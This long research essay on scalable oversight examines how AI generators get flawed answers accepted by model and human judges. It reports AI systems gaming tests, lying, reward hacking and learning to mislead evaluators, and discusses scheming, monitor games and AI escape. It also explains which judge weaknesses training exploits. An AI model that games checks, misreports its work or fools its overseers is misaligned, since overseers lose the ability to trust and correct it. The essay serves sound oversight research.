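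Wentworth answered that this only works when the system reports a problem. When he asks a model whether an analysis is missing something important, he can usually confirm a gap it points out, but if it finds none, he can't confirm that nothing is missing. A generator can therefore get a flawed analysis accepted just by leaving something out, which takes no effort.

### Whether there will be time to correct mistakes

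Leike has become more optimistic since 2022. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable, although early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning behaved worryingly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, often cheated on the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. A judge that a generator fools this year can then be better next year. According to Transformer, Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time for this.

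Correcting judges in this way depends on somebody finding out that they were wrong. Developers could catch a model cheating on its tests because they could read the code it used to cheat. But if a research plan fails only when applied to much more capable systems, developers won't see that failure while they are deciding whether to accept the plan.

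## Counting the convincing falsehoods among possible outputs

Wentworth's claim that few of the research proposals that look good are good relies on a counting argument. Most questions have one or a few right answers and a huge number of wrong ones. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, there are 999,999 wrong answers. A judge who accepts only one in a thousand of these would still accept about 1,000 wrong answers and only one right one. For an essay or a research plan, the imbalance is far greater. It seems to follow that a generator that searches only for answers the judge will accept will almost always produce a false one.

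It doesn't follow, because generators don't produce every possible answer equally often.

### When accepted falsehoods outnumber accepted truths

Let *p* be the probability that the generator's answer is right, and write TPR and FPR for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. As with repeated guessing, accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted right ones when (1 − *p*) × FPR is greater than *p* × TPR, or in other words when

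FPR / TPR > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the generator is right. The number of possible wrong answers doesn't appear, so it matters only if it affects *p* or the judge's error rates.

Suppose a fairly good judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a generator gives it 10,000 answers:

| Generator is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
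|---|---|---|---|
| **1% of the time** | 90 | 495 | 5.5 to 1 for wrong answers |
| **20% of the time** | 1,800 | 400 | 4.5 to 1 for right answers |
| **60% of the time** | 5,400 | 200 | 27 to 1 for right answers |

This judge approves equal numbers of true and false outputs when the generator is right one time in 19, or about 5% of the time. If the generator is right less often, most of what the judge approves is false.

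Many judges have a much higher break-even point. Gupta and Joshi report that one language model, judging solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. At those rates, most of the accepted solutions are wrong whenever the generator is right less than about 29% of the time. Another model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which puts its break-even point at about 3%. Its approval therefore remains informative on much harder questions. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because researchers had created the wrong answers it judged artificially, by corrupting solutions.

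Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how far adding judges can lower the break-even point. If two judges like the one in the table both had to approve, and their mistakes were independent, they would accept 81% of right answers and 0.25% of wrong ones. The generator would then need to be right only about once in 300 tries. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models together were worth only about two independent votes.

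### What happens when the generator improves

A more capable generator is right more often, which raises *p*. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot, which raises the false-positive rate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured the second effect in *Variation in Verification* (2025) by having 15 language models judge each other's solutions to problems with known answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

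Nobody had trained these generators to convince the judges. Zhou and colleagues think the difference arises because weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. A strong model may overlook a case and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution is as coherent as a correct one.

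Whether this outweighs the gain in accuracy depends on the question. Suppose for simplicity that the judge accepts every right answer. The judge's false-positive rate rose by a factor of 2.6, so the share of accepted answers that are right increases only if the generator's odds of being right rise by more than that. If the stronger model raises accuracy from 20% to 60%, the odds rise sixfold, and accepted right answers go from being slightly outnumbered by wrong ones to outnumbering them 1.8 to 1. If it raises accuracy from 1% to 2%, the odds only double, and the number of accepted wrong answers per right one grows from 32 to 41. A more capable generator therefore makes the judge's approval more trustworthy on questions the generator becomes able to answer, but less trustworthy on those it still almost always gets wrong.

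Harder questions also make judges worse. In these experiments, judges rejected more correct answers as difficulty rose, often because they worked out their own solution, got it wrong, and marked down the correct answer for disagreeing. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught, so the ratio of FPR to TPR rises as *p* falls. Using a better judge didn't help much with the strongest generators' answers, where GPT-4o had little advantage over a far smaller model.

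*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) looked at whether models' explanations help people and other models judge their answers. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger models and further training made answers much more accurate, but the explanations became no more helpful, and sometimes less helpful, particularly when the answer was wrong. This result is weaker than the jump from 32% to 83%, but it also gives no sign that mistakes become easier to detect as models improve.

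### Why a count needs a probability

All these calculations start from a known *p*. When *p* is unknown, counting the possible answers and treating them all as equally likely doesn't give a single value for it, because there are many ways to count them.

In a famous example from 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a straight line drawn at random between two points on a circle's edge is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. Choosing the two endpoints at random gives one third, while choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives one quarter. Both methods treat every possibility as equally likely, but the first counts pairs of endpoints and the second counts midpoints.

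Counting possible answers also doesn't show how likely someone is to get the right one, because the count leaves out how people arrive at an answer. In the problem about Randy, Peter and Quincy's pictures, one positive whole number below 100 is right and 98 are wrong, so the right answer would be very unlikely if someone picked a number at random. But the solution takes four additions, and someone who gets each of them right nine times in ten will get the total right about 66% of the time.

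Researchers have debated counting arguments at length in connection with scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a "strict counting argument", which says that more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer. This assumes that training selects at random among all the models that do well. Carlsmith gives more weight to a less direct version. He also notes that because the range of possible goals seems infinite, the argument needs a measure (a rule for assigning probability to each part of the range) rather than a literal count.

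Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized such reasoning in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They pointed out that it would also prove that neural networks can't learn. For any set of training examples, far more functions fit the examples but fail on new cases than fit both, yet trained networks often do well on new cases. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found working proteins because hardly any of the possible proteins would work.

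Defenders of counting reply that it is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, and that a rare outcome becomes likely only if some process specifically favours it. Critics answer that such processes may be common. For example, almost no possible string of DNA would build an animal with legs, but many animals have them.

This dispute is easier to settle for answers than for goals, because we can sample a thousand answers from a model and check them against an answer key, but we can't sample and inspect a thousand goals. Once we know how many answers are right, counting the imaginable wrong ones adds nothing. That count is harder to dismiss for questions without an answer key, but the model's record on similar questions is probably still a better guide.

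Training changes *p*, so a generator that is usually right at first may not stay that way, and measuring it before training isn't enough. Whether it stays right depends on which of the judge's mistakes the training process can find.

### Convincing falsehoods that nobody can find

A judge's weaknesses do no harm if nobody can find a way to exploit them, as with the contracts that share a hash. *Sorting out zero-knowledge* (Brassard and Crépeau, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of protocol for convincing a judge. In a proof, even a generator with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. In an argument, the judge's confidence rests on an assumption, such as that the generator has no fast way to factor large numbers. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) gives an early protocol of the second kind.

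Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, gave a design that lets the judge check a long proof by reading very little of it. Micali built on that design, which works roughly like this:

1. The generator rewrites its proof in a longer, redundant form. If the claim is false, checking a few random places will expose the attempt at least half the time, whatever the generator wrote.
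2. It hashes the pieces of this text, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short fingerprint of the whole text remains. It sends the judge the fingerprint.
3. The judge picks a few places at random. The generator reveals those pieces, along with the hashes that connect them to the fingerprint.
4. The judge repeats the check. After 100 independent checks, a false claim has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of surviving.

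The fingerprint stops the generator from changing its text after it sees which pieces the judge will check. Micali notes that a dishonest generator could otherwise invent suitable pieces on the spot and succeed every time. To change its text undetected, the generator would have to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

False proofs still exist, and Micali calls this "controlled inconsistency". The judge can decide how much computing power a cheat would need by setting what Micali calls the security parameter. When generators get more powerful, the judge can use a longer fingerprint, which adds a little to the judge's work and vastly more to a cheat's. So a growing capability gap need not favour falsehood. This protection depends on the generator having limited computing power and on nobody discovering a shortcut.

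Many practical systems use a hash function, instead of questions from the judge, to choose which places the generator must reveal. This method is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found attacks on it that give the generator a shortcut to a convincing falsehood. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, thought their result was exciting in theory but doubted it would break real systems, because it applied only to "highly contrived" situations.

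### Whether people have the same protection

Nobody has shown that falsehoods capable of convincing a human judge are hard to find. Unlike cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to make collisions impractical to find, human judgment was not designed to resist such searches. Psychologists have catalogued many of its weaknesses. For example, even professional judges give too much weight to the first number they hear. More time and better assistants probably make a judge harder to fool, but nobody can say by how much, so people have no equivalent of a cryptographic security parameter.

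A generator may not need to test its arguments on many human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks gave one side an unfair advantage in debates judged by people. The researchers first showed candidate debates to a language model and kept only those in which the trick had shifted the model's verdict. If enough of the same tricks work on both models and people, a generator could do most of its searching on a model, which is fast and cheap, and then use the results on people.

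People catch many mistakes, but these may be a poor guide to the ones they will face. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the mistakes left after optimization are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice. It also predicts that AI systems will make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. A reviewer's false-positive rate could then be far lower on colleagues' work than on AI systems' work.

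Cryptographic methods can still reduce the number of human judgments needed to check a result. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a long task, such as checking a contract, whose result depends on many separate human judgments. The generator claims to know what all the judgments would be and what result they lead to, and the judge verifies this by asking people only a few of the questions. The method works if the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. If the task tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, the judge needs some fixed multiple of 100 human judgments, even if the whole task involves millions.

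In some important tasks, changing a single answer can change the result. If one bad clause out of a hundred makes a contract unacceptable, for example, the judge has to check every clause. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people. That helps with occasional slips, but not with a question that most people get wrong. Their method stops the generator from lying about what people would say, but people may still be mistaken.

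*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is likewise concerned mainly with systematic human errors, such as those caused by appeals to emotion, rather than random ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes rules under which an argument wins only if it would hold up if a certain fraction of human answers were wrong. A commenter asked how anyone could measure that fraction when many of the questions have no known answer. This is a serious problem for any such guarantee, because it depends on estimating how often people are wrong on questions where nobody can check their answers.

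### Which flaw training finds first

With AI judges, researchers can study the search for mistakes directly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. Training can reinforce a bad answer only when the model produces it and the judge accepts it. For each pattern of bad answer, they therefore multiplied the model's propensity (the share of its answers that fit the pattern) by the judge's false-positive rate, and called the product exposure. At 256 answers per training step, a pattern that makes up 2% of the answers and fools the judge half the time would be rewarded about 2.6 times per step.

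Researchers studied 14 known response patterns that don't solve the problem but fool some judges. Each judge had the correct answer to compare with. The judges whose accuracy they measured were between 93% and 99% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but one of those judges accepted one of the patterns on 90% of problems.

The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers with examples of each pattern. They made three versions of the model, with each pattern at a different level in each version. Then they trained the models on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with one of seven judges as the only source of reward.

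The models learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns. The pattern they exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. In three more runs with the most vulnerable judge and no planted patterns, the model exploited no flaw. That judge would have accepted a lot of nonsense, but the model produced too little of it for training to reinforce.

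In these runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is a lot. Lyu and colleagues also did six runs with only two patterns, planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six. In two of these runs, which used the same judge, the measurements before training were:

| Run | Pattern | Share of the model's answers | Judge accepts | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first |
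|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| **1** | B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| **2** | B | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| **2** | C | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Pattern B was equally convincing in both runs. It lost the first run because the model rarely produced it, but won the second even though the model produced pattern C more often. Someone who examined only the judge would have predicted the first result incorrectly, and someone who examined only the model would have been wrong about the second.

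A judge's overall accuracy was a particularly bad guide to whether models would exploit it. One judge was an ordinary model, and another was a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original. It accepted two of the patterns much more often than the original did.

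All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the model had originally solved only once or twice in eight tries. The learning algorithm compares rewards within each problem, so one more reward makes little difference on an easy problem, where most answers are rewarded. On a hard problem, a nonsense answer that fools the judge may be the only one rewarded, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that it then pushes the model about 2.6 times as strongly as it would on an easy problem. Hard problems therefore favour falsehood both because right answers are scarcer and because each wrong answer that fools the judge has more effect on training.

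These experiments used one small model and patterns that people already knew about. A larger model might produce convincing falsehoods that nobody has thought to test for, so nobody could calculate their exposure. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw that a model exploits. In several runs, the model later switched to a second pattern that the judge accepted more often.

The number of flaws in a judge does matter when someone tries to repair it. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern the model had exploited before and repeated the training from the same starting point. The model exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

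## Training a generator to please a single judge

A judge can be helpful on ordinary answers and badly wrong about the answers it likes best. Suppose a judge gives every answer a score. Correct answers score 1 on average and wrong ones score 0, so a high score looks like a sign of correctness. But the wrong answers' scores are more spread out. In standard notation, correct answers follow the bell curve N(1, 1) and wrong ones N(0, 4), where the first number is the average and the second is the variance, a measure of spread. If the generator produces equal numbers of each, the odds that an answer with score *s* is correct are

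2 × exp(*s*²/8 − (*s* − 1)²/2) to 1.

At a score of 2, correct answers are twice as likely as wrong ones. Wrong answers become more likely above a score of about 2.85, and at a score of 6 they are about 1,500 times as likely as correct ones.

Now let the generator write several answers and submit the one with the highest score:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the top-scoring answer is correct |
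|---|---|
| **1** | 50% |
| **2** | 59% |
| **10** | 47% |
| **100** | about 10% |
| **1,000** | about 0.3% |

Using a judge to select the best answer helps when there are few candidates, but the same judge does harm when there are many. A developer who tested it on pairs of answers would conclude that it was useful, which is true only for small amounts of selection.

The reversal depends on the scores of wrong answers varying more than those of correct answers. If both sets of scores had a variance of 1, the odds in favour of a correct answer would be about 4.5 to 1 at a score of 2 and 245 to 1 at a score of 6, so more selection would always help. If the scores of correct answers varied more, strong selection would favour correct answers even if their average score were lower.

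It seems plausible that the scores of wrong answers often vary more than those of correct ones. There are many ways to be wrong, and while most look bad, a few happen to have qualities the judge overrates. This isn't true of every judge, since a proof checker such as Lean gives no invalid proof a high score. For other judges, it is hard to tell in advance whether wrong answers vary more, because very high scores are rare until something searches for them.

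Zhou tested this kind of selection on programming problems. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and also judged them, without seeing the tests that decided whether they worked. With one program per problem, the share the judge approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the judge picked the program it rated highest out of 16, the difference grew to 59 points. The share of chosen programs that worked hardly changed, from 27% to 29%, so the judge's approval had become almost no evidence that a program worked.

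### A test with human judges

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether training teaches a generator to fool people. One of their generators answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from models that imitated people's ratings. Another generator wrote Python programs for competition problems and was rewarded when a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The experiment used easy tests because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

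People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 evaluators had the text in front of them and three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The false-positive rates, measured on questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, were:

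| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stories** | Ratings of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Stories** | General ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programs** | Two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the higher approval wasn't due to laziness.

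Both generators invented evidence about the stories, but the trained one's was more believable. It also argued consistently for its answer, whereas the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained code generator wrote more tangled programs, which left evaluators relying on their own tests. One of these programs passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the full set.

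As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The generators became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the generators had learned to persuade because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues' result looks weaker now. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length before giving them to the generator. They checked the shortened stories with a language model, which judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were never given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the generator learned to pick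 the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the generator and the reward model, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the other changes but withheld part of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell. Wen's team told them that the missing information was part of the design, because hurried people can't check long documents either. They replied that the paper hadn't mentioned this, and that developers would normally treat it as a bug.

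In the original story experiment, the generator had no way to get most answers right, so it could earn more reward only by sounding right. Once it could read the story, being right became the easier way to earn reward. The experiment is good evidence that a generator can learn to convince people of wrong answers even when they have the text and three minutes to check it, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF usually teaches this.

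Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The programming result has had less scrutiny. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues dispute that this experiment measured how strong the effect normally is, but not that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

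### Judge quality or the capability gap

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge easy to hack. Some think the judge's own quality matters most, in which case developers could build a good enough judge and keep using it as generators improve. Others think the capability gap between the generator and the judge matters most, which would mean judges have to improve as fast as generators do.

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the generator. In their experiments, both with and without debate, a judge was less robust when it could no longer reason before its verdict. But weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the capability gap, so either could explain the result.

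Wang trained two generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of different sizes from several model families, in 12 pairings. On 200 school mathematics problems kept out of training, the smaller generator started at 33% accuracy and the larger at 61%.

Wang measured each judge's discrimination before training as the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The depth of hacking is how far the false-positive rate rises towards 100%, as a share of the distance it had left. A judge that goes from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47% has moved 31 points out of a possible 84, which is a depth of 0.37. For the smaller generator, the results after 150 training steps were:

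| Judge (billions of parameters) | Discrimination | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after training | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 (7)** | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| **Qwen2.5 (3)** | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| **Llama (8)** | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| **OLMo (7)** | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| **Llama (3)** | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
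| **OLMo (1)** | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| **Qwen2.5 (1.5)** | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |

The smallest OLMo judge ended up approving practically everything from a generator that was right 2% of the time. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings. The generators wrote confident but wrong solutions rather than special phrases that trigger approval, and the accepted mistakes were mostly ordinary. Of the 220 that Wang examined, 127 were errors of method, such as a missing step, and 54 were arithmetic slips.

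A developer watching the training could easily have missed this, because accuracy on the training attempts rose in 11 of the 12 pairings before falling again. Wang checked four of these 11 and found that the generators had mostly become more consistent, giving the answer they were already most likely to give instead of sampling others. That answer was correct no more often than before.

Across all 12 pairings, judges with better discrimination tended to be hacked less deeply. The rank correlation was −0.69, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The uncertainty range, from −0.94 to −0.14, is wide but excludes zero. Size was a weaker predictor. Within each family the larger judge did better, but the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

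Wang had also planned two comparisons before running them. In both, the pairing in which the judge had the larger lead over its generator should have held out at least as long, if the gap sets the pace. In both, it gave way sooner:

| Generator and judge (billions of parameters) | Judge's size relative to generator's | Steps until depth reached 0.5 | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 and 3** | 6.3 times | 26 | 0.82 |
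| **1.5 and 7** | 4.9 times | 90 | 0.41 |
| **0.5 and 1.5** | 3.1 times | 19 | 0.98 |
| **1.5 and 3** | 2.0 times | 37 | 0.65 |

The pairing that lasted longer had the better judge each time, despite that judge's smaller lead.

This counts against the simplest version of the gap view, but the evidence is limited. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and 12 pairings were too few for Wang to establish statistically that discrimination predicts hacking better than the gap does. The judges also answered yes or no without reasoning first.

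A judge's discrimination also depends on the generator. Wang paired four judges with both generators, and all four were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the larger generator wrote them. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge's discrimination, for instance, fell from 0.74 to 0.68. A more capable generator may therefore cause harm by lowering the judge's discrimination, in which case the two views partly describe the same thing.

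Nearly all the judges were at least as large as their generators, whereas the worry about future systems is that the judge will be smaller. The one exception had 0.6 billion parameters and judged the 1.5-billion-parameter generator. It could solve 58.5% of the problems and the generator 61%, so it wasn't clearly weaker. Training hacked it no sooner than it hacked a judge of the generator's own size, but both ended with depths above 0.96, so the smaller judge could not have done noticeably worse on that measure.

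Wang also trained both generators with the answer key as the reward. The larger one gained 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is little evidence against that judge. Its collapse under the weak judges is stronger evidence against them, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% with the answer key.

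### Hacking without a capability gap

Zhou used the same model as generator and judge, so the two started with equal ability. The 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems with little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou then trained it on pairs of its own answers, one it had accepted as judge and one it had rejected. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy didn't widen.

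Zhou and Wang agree that a judge's approval can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy, even when the generator is no stronger than its judge. They differ on how much a better judge helps. In Zhou's experiment, a 14-billion-parameter judge not used in training accepted 57% of the generator's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Judges from two other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training. When Zhou trained the generator to satisfy three judges from different families at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

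Wang found much less spillover. Mistakes that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly worked on a Llama judge, and those that fooled the larger Qwen judges worked only partly. One possible explanation is that a weak judge rewards mistakes only a weak judge would accept, while a stronger judge forces the generator towards mistakes that also fool other judges.

Zhou also repeated the training with larger models, each judging itself. The original 8-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate rose from 44% to 93%, and the 14-billion-parameter judge's rose from 60% to 89%. The 4-billion-parameter judge's rate had risen from 65% to 89%, so larger judges were no harder to fool when the generator grew with them. That fits the gap view better than Wang's results do, although each figure comes from only 128 problems and larger models aren't always better judges.

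Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's reduced its false-positive rate to 1.2%. Merely telling it to recompute the answer had left the rate at 72%, apparently because the generator's answer kept influencing the calculation. Zhou explains that if the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

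This protection fails when the judge is much weaker than the generator, because it depends on the judge being able to do the task itself. A judge that can solve 40% of the problems could in principle accept up to 60% of the wrong answers. It would also reject correct answers to problems it can't solve, so the generator would get no reward for solving them. On the programming problems, committing first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

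Zhou's results also show a limit on how much a more capable generator can inflate its score on a fixed set of problems. The judge's pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't overstate accuracy by more than the generator's error rate. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% and the judge overstated it by only 9 points. The overstatement can become large again when developers move the generator to problems it usually gets wrong.

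### Measuring oversight across a gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the chance that oversight succeeds from the abilities of the overseer and the system being overseen. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to outwit an overseer. The overseer is a judge hearing a debate, a reviewer looking for a hidden flaw in a program, villagers looking for a killer among them in the party game Mafia, or a monitor trying to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

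They rated the models in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. They then compared those ratings with the models' general ability, for which they used scores from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Finally, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing a chain of intermediate overseers where that helped:

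| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| **Debate** | 51.7% |
| **Mafia** | 13.5% |
| **Hidden flaw in a program** | 10.0% |
| **Escape** | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

Wang cites this work as support for the gap view, but its results are more mixed. In the debate and escape games, the overseer's rating rose with general ability, while the other side's barely changed. If that pattern holds, the overseer's ability decides the result, and the gap matters only because a wider one usually means a weaker overseer, which is close to Wang's conclusion. In the programming game, stronger models gained a lot from hiding flaws, but mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Among the programs that worked, the reviewer was no more likely to miss a flaw from a stronger model.

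Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive but didn't train them to. Their games therefore measure how persuasive models already are, whereas Wang and Zhou measured what happens when a generator gets hundreds of chances to learn what a judge accepts. Even if general ability helps a generator little in a single game, practice might help it a lot.

### What a test with weaker judges would need

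None of these experiments trains generators against judges that are clearly worse at the task while varying the gap and the judge separately. Three pairings would be enough to make the two views predict different things. Suppose two generators solve 80% and 60% of the problems, and two judges solve 60% and 40%:

| Generator solves | Judge solves | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 60% | 20 points |
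| **60%** | 40% | 20 points |
| **80%** | 40% | 40 points |

If the severity of judge hacking during training depends on the gap, the two pairings with a 20-point gap should show similar amounts of hacking and the third should show more. If it depends on the judge's quality, the two pairings with the weaker judge should show similar amounts and the first should show less.

Researchers would have to measure how well each judge solves the problems, because a judge's size is an unreliable guide to its ability. Kenton and colleagues did this by giving their judge the generator's task. The judge solved about two thirds of the problems, slightly more than the generator could at first, but the generator soon overtook it. Because the gap in ability between the two changes during training, researchers would need to keep measuring it.

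The judges should come from one model family and use the same instructions, because models of the same size differed so much between families in Wang's study. They also have to be good enough at the start for an increase in hacking to be visible. A control with the answer key would have to show that both generators can learn from the problems, which Wang's smaller generator may not have been able to do. Lyu and colleagues found that the flaw a generator exploits first depends on its own tendencies as well as the judge's errors, so researchers should record which mistakes each generator makes before training. Otherwise, a stronger generator might do better against a judge only because it started out making more of the mistakes that judge accepts.

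## What it costs to lie and stay consistent

The judges in Wang's and Zhou's experiments saw finished answers and couldn't ask about them. A judge who can ask questions may be harder to fool, because a lie has to fit with everything else the liar says. Someone who really ate at a restaurant last Friday can say who sat where, who paid and how everyone got home by remembering the evening, and those details won't contradict each other if they're true. A liar has to invent the details, remember them, and keep them consistent with the menu, the bank statement and whatever the other guests might say.

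If keeping a lie consistent takes a lot of effort, that weakens the argument that lying gets easier as tasks get harder. A judge could make lying harder just by asking more questions, which would add little work for honest speakers.

### How much effort lying takes

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants, that used computers to time true and false answers. In one common design, people answer the same yes-or-no questions truthfully when the text is one colour and falsely when it is another. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average. The standardised difference (*d*), which is the average delay divided by how much the delay varies between people, was 1.05 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. If the delays follow a bell curve, about 85% of people are slower when they lie.

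Suchotzki and colleagues think a liar has to keep the truth in mind, stop it from slipping out, and watch how the listener is reacting. But someone who falsely answers "yes" invents almost nothing and has nothing to remember afterwards. The 115-millisecond delay therefore comes mostly from holding back the truth, and is weak evidence of how hard it is to keep up a long story.

The delay almost vanishes when people try to hide it. In 17 studies where participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for instance by slowing down their true answers, *d* was only 0.13, which could be chance. Two older reviews of ordinary interviews found differences of 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute the small differences in interviews to crude measurement, since many interviewers used stopwatches and asked few questions, but a judge in a real conversation has the same difficulty.

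A judge may be unable to detect the extra effort that lying takes, because a liar can slow down every true answer to match the lies.

### Whether judges notice

People are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who had no training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. They believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies.

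The psychologist Aldert Vrij proposed exposing liars by giving them more to do. An interviewer might ask for the story in reverse order, set a second task, or ask unexpected questions. Liars are already working harder than people telling the truth, so the extra load should hurt their performance more.

In timed tests, an added mental burden does not slow lies more than true answers. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 studies in which people answered with and without such a burden, such as remembering a string of letters or using a foreign language. The burden slowed true answers from 1,019 to 1,054 milliseconds but left lies at about 1,200, so the standardised gap between them shrank from 1.45 to 1.28. The gap widened in only two studies and narrowed in eight. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that the burden makes the truth harder to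 recall, so honest people start to respond more like liars. The narrowing came mainly from unpublished studies, and the published ones averaged almost no effect, but neither group supports Vrij's prediction that the gap would widen.

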